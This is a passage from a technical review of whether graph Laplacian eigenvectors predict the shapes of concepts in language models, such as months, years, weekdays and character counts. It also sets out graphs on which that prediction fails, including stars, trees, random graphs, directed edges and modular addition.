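$$\left(1 - \sigma^2\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\right)e^{-|x|/\sigma} = 2\sigma\,\delta(x) .$$

Here $\delta$ is an infinitely narrow spike at zero, and $-d^2/dx^2$ is the continuous Laplacian on a line. The eigenvectors of $K$ are still waves, but at the ends they head towards zero with a slope equal to their height divided by $\sigma$, whereas waves on the plain chain level off. (Mean-centring afterwards shifts the symmetric waves.) The frequencies are therefore not whole multiples of one another. With $\sigma = 2$, the equations give the two frequencies in the House voting model, which uses the same exponential. As $\sigma$ grows, the waves approach the plain chain's cosines.

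The word embeddings followed the predicted curves, with small kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that their years have different co-occurrence patterns from other years. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so it also had similar vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935, as though extra edges joined them in the graph.

These waves also explain why a linear probe can recover the year from a model's activations. Karkada and colleagues proved that on a long sequence that wraps round, a probe on $r$ components can reduce the squared error, relative to the variance, to about $1.2/(r-1)$. The numbers on such a sequence jump where the ends meet, and a jump is hard to build from smooth waves. An open chain has no jump, and on a long plain one the slowest half wave alone accounts for 98.6% of the variance in position.

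The experiment used probes trained on 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested on the others. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. At 60 components, the training error vanished and the test error rose sharply, but a penalty on large weights removed this peak.

The shape of calendar dates also depends on the model's task. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, looked for the linear projection of the activations that best reproduced each of several shapes, then scored each projection on held-out activations. A circle fitted best when the task was to say whose event came first, but separate clusters fitted better when it was to say who was born in a particular season. Events of the twentieth century came closer to a semicircle, much like the arc of a chain graph.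 A fixed table of co-occurrences can't explain the change from a circle to clusters, because the training text was the same in both cases.

### A curve for counting characters

A second chain, found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, has character counts as its nodes instead of words. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to count the characters on the current line to predict where the line will break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance, and the counts lay in order along a twisting curve in those six dimensions.

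A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The slowest half wave of a plain chain would predict it just as well by itself, so the counts need not lie on a straight line.

To explain the twists, Gurnee and colleagues considered 150 vectors around a circle, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to the rest. They kept only the five leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix. In the reduced space, similarity falls with distance, drops below zero and then rises again, as it does in the model. This is equivalent to the spectral embedding of a ring, because the similarity matrix acts as an adjacency matrix whose five leading eigenvectors are the constant pattern and the first two pairs of waves. In a second simulation, points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled all others, and the same ripples appeared. The attraction lowers the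 Dirichlet energy, while the repulsion keeps the points from collapsing together.

Counts match a graph less closely than months do. Gurnee and colleagues used a ring in both simulations to avoid dealing with ends, and they didn't compare the model's PCs with a chain's eigenvectors. They also found ten dictionary directions that each respond to a range of counts. These ranges widen as the count grows, which an evenly weighted chain wouldn't predict. The model builds the count from the lengths of the tokens on the line, so the edges don't come from word co-occurrence. The edge weights would have to reflect how easily the model confuses two counts, and nobody measured these weights beforehand.

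The evidence that the model uses this curve is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation at the end of a 42-character line with the average activation for other character counts, changing only the six dimensions of the curve. This changed whether the model broke the line. They also found attention heads that apply a linear map to the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The heads then respond most when the line is nearly full. One map works for every line width because the counts and the widths lie in the same order on similar curves.

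### Deleting the links between months

If the months form a circle because they co-occur with each other, removing those co-occurrences should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues tested this on word embeddings. They summarise the test as removing all sentences in which two months appear, but they actually edited the co-occurrence table. For every pair of months, they replaced the observed frequency with the frequency expected by chance, which sets all 144 month–month entries of $M^\star$ to zero. They left the other entries, about 625 million, unchanged and computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings.

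The months still formed a circle in the right order, with May again left out of the PCs, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted entries. Embeddings with 25,000 dimensions could have reproduced the zeros, but these had 1,000, so they kept only the strongest patterns in the whole table, including a seasonal one.

The pattern survives because many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, while "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. Suppose a table $B$ holds the strengths between months and seasonal words, and ignore the links among the seasonal words themselves. With the month–month entries at zero, the full matrix is

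$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & B\\ B^\top & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let an eigenvector of $M$ have the values $u$ on the months and $v$ on the seasonal words, with eigenvalue $\mu$. Then $Bv = \mu u$ and $B^\top u = \mu v$, so

$$BB^\top u = \mu^2 u .$$

The values on the months are therefore an eigenvector of $BB^\top$. To get the matrix entry for December and January, multiply each seasonal word's strengths with the two months and sum these products over all seasonal words. A word like "ski", which is associated with both months, links them even if the months never appear together. If the seasonal words are spread evenly over the year and each word's strength with a month depends only on the distance between them, $BB^\top$ is again a weighted ring.

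Karkada and colleagues checked this with a table of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words. The circle appeared even without month–month entries. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. They had chosen the seasonal words for their strong alignment with the month vectors, so it is not surprising that these worked well. Adding more randomly chosen words also helped, but more slowly.

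A graph of only the months would have no edges after the deletion, so every pattern on it would have zero energy and the Laplacian would predict no shape. The vectors must therefore follow a larger graph that includes the rest of the vocabulary, in which the months are among many nodes on a seasonal loop. In ordinary text, the months-only graph predicts the circle correctly because the same seasons shape the links between months.

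The edited table preserves the links between months and other words, but deleting real sentences would weaken them. The experiment also covers only word embeddings, and a language model trained on text without such sentences might behave differently.

### Seven states or a continuous circle

If the circle represents time, the space between Monday and Tuesday might represent the hours between them. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved Monday's vector towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B, with some checks in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

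They drew a smooth closed curve through the average vectors of the seven days and moved the activation along it in equal steps. At layer 2, this changed the model's output little near each day and quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affected a late layer. The table gives this sensitivity between the days divided by its value at the days.

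| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The steps are clear along the curve in the two larger models, but the effect over all directions is small, and in GPT-2 XL it is almost absent. Part of the effect comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, although the pattern remained when Gupta and colleagues removed these from the output. They treat low sensitivity as a sign of naturally occurring activations, but acknowledge that researchers have not yet established how reliable this sign is.

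Their other tests looked for anything that the model might store between the days.

In sentences such as "It was 9pm on Monday", the hour moved the day's vector by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Nearly all the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. In prompts that asked for an hour, moving the day halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift along the main direction from early to late changed the prediction by one to two hours.

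When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days rather than between them. They moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. For adjacent days, the two groups of activations were too close to separate cleanly.

In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the vectors for each day were widely scattered, and some fell between the days. Gupta and colleagues then put each of the seven days in turn into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each one. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven separate clusters, because the surrounding text had mostly shifted all seven vectors together.

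These results are consistent with the prediction for the weekday graph. That graph has seven nodes, so each eigenvector has seven values and gives no position for a point between Monday and Tuesday. Seven clusters in calendar order around a circle therefore match the prediction as well as a continuous ring would. The results also suggest that when the model uses the circle, its later layers mostly respond to which day is nearest.

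The time-of-day test does count against a different graph, in which the week is a single ring of 168 hours. On that ring, Monday's hours would extend about 26° in each direction, halfway to Sunday and halfway to Tuesday. The vectors moved much less. A graph that combines a ring of days with separate links between hours fits better. Its patterns for days and hours are at right angles, as they nearly were in the model.

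A continuous circle is more plausible when the points in between are themselves concepts. When Karkada and colleagues treated each of the 365 calendar dates as a single word, the dates' embeddings filled in the loop between the months, because each date was a node with its own co-occurrences.

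## Graphs on which the prediction fails

The prediction works well for a ring because the ring's two smoothest non-constant Laplacian eigenvectors have clearly lower eigenvalues than the rest and together place each node at a different point. Many graphs lack one or both of these properties. On such graphs, a system's PCs can match the Laplacian eigenvectors exactly without showing the graph's structure, or the eigenvectors may not determine a particular picture.

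### A long rectangle drawn as a curve

Each eigenvalue of an open 3 × 10 grid is the sum of one eigenvalue from a chain of ten and one from a chain of three. Besides zero, the chain of ten has eigenvalues 0.098, 0.382, 0.824 and so on, and the chain of three has 1 and 3. The three smoothest informative patterns therefore vary only along the long side, and the fourth, with eigenvalue 1, is the first to vary along the short side. In a plot of the first two or three patterns, the three nodes of each column coincide, so the grid looks exactly like a chain of ten.

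*How can we naturally order and organize graph Laplacian eigenvectors?* (Saito, 2018) gives the general rule that if the long side has between $K$ and $K+1$ times as many nodes as the short side, the first $K$ informative patterns vary only along the long side.

Researchers in manifold learning call these extra patterns repeated eigendirections. More data won't remove them, because they also occur on a continuous strip (*Parsimonious Representation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Through Manifold Learning*, 2015). A long strip also produces a horseshoe, but unlike the model of the House votes, it has a second variable, its width. The review *Manifold learning* (2023) warns that a horseshoe can be a sign of a collapsed dimension.

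One fix is to skip eigenvectors that vary along a direction earlier ones already cover. *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios* (Chen and Meilă, 2019) searches the first 20 eigenvectors for a small set that varies in independent directions at each point, with a penalty on large eigenvalues. The user sets the dimension of the surface, the number of coordinates and the strength of the penalty. Even though the search always keeps the first eigenvector, there are 969 possible sets of four. The test stays strict if a researcher selects the eigenvectors using only the graph. Selecting among a network's principal components until a sheet appears gives much weaker evidence.

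Changing the edge weights also works. If the edges across the short side have a weight of 0.3, the smoothest pattern across that side has an eigenvalue of 0.3 and comes second, so the first two patterns give a flat sheet. But the picture then depends on the relative strength of the two kinds of relation, which has to be measured beforehand.

### Stars and random graphs

In a star of ten nodes, one hub has an edge to each of nine leaves, as "fruit" might to nine kinds of fruit. Any pattern that is zero at the hub and adds up to zero over the leaves is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. There are eight independent patterns of this kind, and the only other informative eigenvalue is 10. (The general rule, which *MagNet* (2021) derives in a paper on neural networks for directed graphs, is that a star of $N$ nodes has one eigenvalue that occurs $N-2$ times.)

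On a star graph with nine leaves, eight Laplacian eigenvectors share the same eigenvalue. A researcher can pick two vectors from their span that put the leaves on a perfect circle in any of 20,160 orders, and all of these fit the graph equally well. Comparing the whole eight-dimensional subspace removes the choice but leaves almost nothing to test, since a random eight-dimensional subspace has an average squared cosine of 8/9 with the predicted one. The distances are slightly more informative. If all eight eigenvectors are scaled equally, the leaves are equidistant, as unrelated vectors would be, and the hub is two thirds as far from each leaf as the leaves are from one another.

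Weak links between the leaves would determine which arrangement the eigenvectors predict. If the leaves also form a ring with edges of weight 0.01, the eight equal eigenvalues spread out between 1.005 and 1.039, and the smoothest pair of eigenvectors places the leaves on a circle in the order of that ring. The prediction then depends on the weakest edges in the graph, which are the hardest to estimate.

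The prediction fails in a different way on a large random graph where every node has ten neighbours. Short loops are rare, so the graph around any node looks like a tree. On a tree, a walk of $2k$ steps that returns to its start takes $k$ steps away and $k$ steps back. There are roughly $4^k$ ways to order these steps and about 9 choices for each step away, which gives about $36^k = 6^{2k}$ walks. The average number of such walks per node equals the average of $\mu^{2k}$ over the eigenvalues $\mu$ of the adjacency matrix $A$. Apart from the constant pattern's eigenvalue of 10, the eigenvalues of $A$ therefore lie roughly between −6 and 6. Since $L = 10I - A$, the informative eigenvalues of $L$ lie roughly between 4 and 16.

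On the random graph, a pattern chosen at random has an average energy of about 10, only 2.5 times that of the smoothest pattern. On a ring of 1,000 nodes, a random pattern has an energy of about 2, compared with 0.00004 for the smoothest. If the random graph also has 1,000 nodes, its 999 informative eigenvalues lie in an interval 12 wide, and no small group of them stands out.

Structure has to be strong enough to rise above this kind of noise. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, calculated how strong for a network that learns the features of items, such as "a canary can fly". Suppose a category has $K_o$ of the $N_o$ items and $K_f$ of the $N_f$ features, and its features occur with probability $p$ inside the category and $q$ elsewhere. The network learns the category only if

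$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}} > 1 .$$

With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category with 40 items and 40 features scores 1.26, and a category with 30 of each scores 0.71.

A random graph has no large-scale shape to recover, so it needs no repair. It is useful as a control because, if a network trained on one produced a neat circle, the circle would have to come from something other than the edges.

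### Trees

Take a tree with a root, two main branches, and a split into two at each of the next two levels, which makes 15 nodes and eight leaves. Its smoothest informative patterns are these:

| Eigenvalue | Number of patterns | What they separate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.097 | 1 | the two main branches |
| 0.268 | 2 | the two halves of one main branch |
| 1 | 5 | sibling leaves (four patterns), the top of the tree from its leaves (one pattern) |

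The first eigenvectors separate the large branches of the tree, but the first three place the eight leaves at only four points, with each pair of siblings at the same point. Separating every pair of siblings takes eight of the 14 dimensions if eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues are kept together. With eight dimensions, the average squared cosine is 0.57 by chance alone.

Saxe and colleagues derive the same order from a different model. In their model, only the leaves of the tree are items, and each feature passes down the tree with a small chance of changing on each branch. A linear network with two layers of weights learns each pattern in a time roughly proportional to $1/s$, where the singular value $s$ measures how strongly the features follow that pattern. If features take the values 1 and −1 and flip with probability 0.1 on each branch, the singular values for main branches, half-branches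 and siblings are in the ratio 1.19 to 0.91 to 0.60. The network therefore takes about twice as long to tell siblings apart as to separate the main branches. A network with one layer of weights learns all the patterns at about the same time.

Saxe and colleagues' theory also covers hierarchies where the broadest split doesn't have the largest eigenvalue. Suppose siblings have a similarity of 0.6, items in different halves of a main branch −0.2, and items in different main branches 0. The pattern that separates the halves then has an eigenvalue of 2.0 in the similarity matrix, compared with 1.2 for the pattern that separates the main branches. Saxe and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why people learn "bird" more easily than "animal" or "robin". A signed similarity matrix can represent items that are less alike than chance, although a Laplacian with non-negative weights can't. But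 the broad shape of the tree then no longer determines the order of the patterns, so the researcher has to measure the similarities.

### A clique with a tail

Real trees are rarely balanced. *Mysteries around the graph Laplacian eigenvalue 4* (2011) reports that on graphs of branching nerve cells from a mouse's retina, eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 4 oscillate over the whole tree or over a single branch. Many of the smooth eigenvectors can therefore lie on one long branch, leaving fewer for the rest of the tree.

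An extreme case is a clique of ten nodes, all joined to one another, with a chain of ten more attached to one of them. The three smallest nonzero eigenvalues are 0.038, 0.213 and 0.542. In the first nonconstant eigenvector, the clique nodes have values of 1 or 0.96, while the chain runs from 0.58 to −2.08. Each of the first ten nonconstant eigenvectors gives the same value to all nine clique nodes that don't touch the chain. Differences among those nine appear only at eigenvalue 10.

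If the common concepts form the clique and a few rare ones form the tail, the leading coordinates describe the rare ones. Using the degree-corrected matrix $I - P$ helps a little, but six patterns still come before the differences within the clique. Removing the tail solves the problem, but a researcher who chooses which concepts to drop after seeing the plot can also drop those that don't fit the prediction. Setting a minimum frequency in advance prevents this.

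### Edges that point one way

Suppose each weekday has a directed edge only to the next day. Averaging the weights in the two directions gives an ordinary undirected ring with edge weights of ½. Reversing every edge before averaging would give the same matrix.

Complex numbers, which have an angle as well as a size, can represent the direction of time. The pattern with the value $e^{2\pi i j/7}$ on day $j$ is an eigenvector of the one-way adjacency matrix, with eigenvalue $e^{2\pi i/7}$. Moving on by a day rotates the pattern by about 51°, or by about −51° if the week runs backward. The real and imaginary parts are the usual cosine and sine, so the points lie on the same circle in both cases and only the eigenvalue differs.

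The magnetic Laplacian encodes the direction of each one-way edge as an angle of $2\pi q$. *Magnetic Eigenmaps for the Visualization of Directed Networks* (2016) uses the angles in this matrix's eigenvectors to draw directed graphs. *Transformers Meet Directed Graphs* (2023) explains that when two routes of different lengths join the same nodes, the edges require conflicting angles, which the eigenvectors can only approximate.

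The price is the free number $q$. *Path Laplacian Encodings for Directed Graphs* (2026) stresses that directed graphs have no unique Laplacian and that $q$ is tunable. For a one-way ring of $n$ nodes, *MagNet* gives the eigenvalues

$$1 - \cos\!\big(2\pi(k/n + q)\big).$$

On the weekday ring, $q = 1/7$ gives the calendar circle an eigenvalue of zero. Setting $q = 2/7$ does the same for the circle that places consecutive days two steps apart, and $q = 3/7$ for the circle that places them three steps apart. A researcher could therefore "predict" any of the three by tuning $q$. In the *MagNet* node-labelling experiments on six real networks, the best $q$ ranged from 0 to 0.25.

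Separate input and output vectors are another way to keep the direction. If the input vectors lie on a circle in calendar order, and each day's output vector equals the previous day's input vector, then Monday's input vector has its largest dot product with Tuesday's output vector. A plot of the input vectors alone still can't show the direction, so the test needs both sets. Separate vectors also allow the zigzags that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found.

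The one-way edges by themselves do not favour the calendar circle either. All the singular values of their adjacency matrix are 1, so an even factorisation leaves the seven days equidistant. Information from several steps restores the calendar circle's advantage. For the one-way week, the successor representation with $\gamma = 0.9$ makes it 1.8 times as wide as the next widest circle.

### Concepts that belong to several graphs

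Animals have a family tree, but they also divide into males and females. Saxe and colleagues call this "cross-cutting structure" and show that it can add patterns that span the branches of the tree. A prediction from the tree alone would miss those patterns.

The days of the week form a ring, but they also divide into working days and a weekend. Both structures can be represented in one graph by adding to the ring an edge of weight 1 between every pair of working days and between Saturday and Sunday. The smoothest non-constant eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1.26, then separates the weekend from the working days. The next, with eigenvalue 4.52, mainly separates Saturday from Sunday. When both eigenvectors are scaled to unit length and used as coordinates, the days still form a loop in calendar order, but Saturday and Sunday are 1.26 apart, while Tuesday and Wednesday are only 0.12 apart.

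Adding the graphs together can therefore explain distorted circles. But it also introduces a free parameter, the weight of the working week relative to the calendar, and researchers could explain many distortions by choosing its value after the fact.

### A graph chosen to fit

With enough freedom over the weights, some graph predicts every possible arrangement. Take the scores of $n$ concepts on a system's PCs, scale each list to length 1, and add further patterns until there are $n-1$ at right angles to one another and to the constant pattern. Call them $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and define

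$$L = \sum_k \lambda_k u_k u_k^\top, \qquad n \le \lambda_1 < \lambda_2 < \dots < n+1 .$$

If every $\lambda_k$ were $n$, this would be the Laplacian of a graph that joins all the nodes with weight 1. Raising the eigenvalues by less than 1 changes each weight by less than 1, so all the weights stay positive. The result is a valid concept graph whose eigenvectors match the PCs exactly and in the right order, whatever the data.

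A graph of the seven weekdays has 21 possible edge weights, but only nine independent numbers describe two matching patterns on its nodes. A perfect fit with freely chosen weights therefore predicts nothing.

Fitting a graph to data is legitimate when the goal is to find the graph. *Learning Laplacian Matrix in Smooth Graph Signal Representations* (2014) looks for edge weights that make given data smooth. The review *Learning graphs from data* (2018) illustrates how much the choice of graph matters with an example in which the same values have energy 1 on one graph and 5 on another. But these methods assume the data are smooth on the graph, so their output can't be evidence that the data are smooth.

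The safest remedy is to choose a rule for the weights before looking at the vectors, as Karkada and colleagues did with co-occurrence counts. A researcher can also fit the weights to one model and test them on another trained on different data. A third option is to allow only sparse graphs with a clear gap after the predicted eigenvalues, which excludes the construction above. A graph fixed in advance will sometimes fail because it is too small, as the months-only graph did without the links between months.

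### Objectives that reward jagged patterns

The prediction can fail even on the right graph if the task needs high-frequency waves. The clearest documented case is addition on a ring, where a network has to add two numbers, starting again from 0 after the highest number. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons on the numbers 0 to 22. Each neuron's weights formed a single wave round the ring, and together the neurons used all 11 possible frequencies. On the graph that joins consecutive numbers in a ring, the eigenvalues of these waves run from 0.074 for the smoothest non-constant wave to 3.98 for the most jagged.

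*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports nearly equal numbers of neurons at every frequency in a generalised version of the task. A network may also use only some of the frequencies. The main model in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) used five of 56, and the number and choice of frequencies varied between training runs.

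Smoothness doesn't matter here because slow waves are no better suited to addition than fast ones. Multiplying every number by 5 changes the frequency of each wave, but the task is still addition, since $5x + 5y = 5(x+y)$.

Using many frequencies helps a network add modulo 23. Suppose the score for a candidate answer $z$ at frequency $k$ is $\cos(2\pi k(x+y-z)/23)$. With a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.963. If the network adds up all 11 frequencies, the correct answer scores 11 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, because the higher frequencies separate answers that a low frequency scores almost equally.

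If the 11 circles are equally wide, the numbers are equidistant and the PCs do not single out any of the circles. The ring still predicts that the patterns will be waves, but no longer predicts which ones come first. The intermediate frequency behind hexagonal grid cells raises a similar problem. It would be easy to change the graph to fit the result. For example, if a network represented the wave that goes round five times most strongly, joining numbers that differ by 9 would make that wave the smoothest.

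A better way to repair the prediction is to use the initial weights. He et al. prove, for a simplified version of the training, that frequencies compete within each neuron. A frequency has the advantage if it starts out large and its phases in the input and output weights are well aligned. A researcher could therefore predict each neuron's frequency before training and check it afterwards. This is a strict test, but it requires the initial weights, which researchers rarely have for a finished language model.
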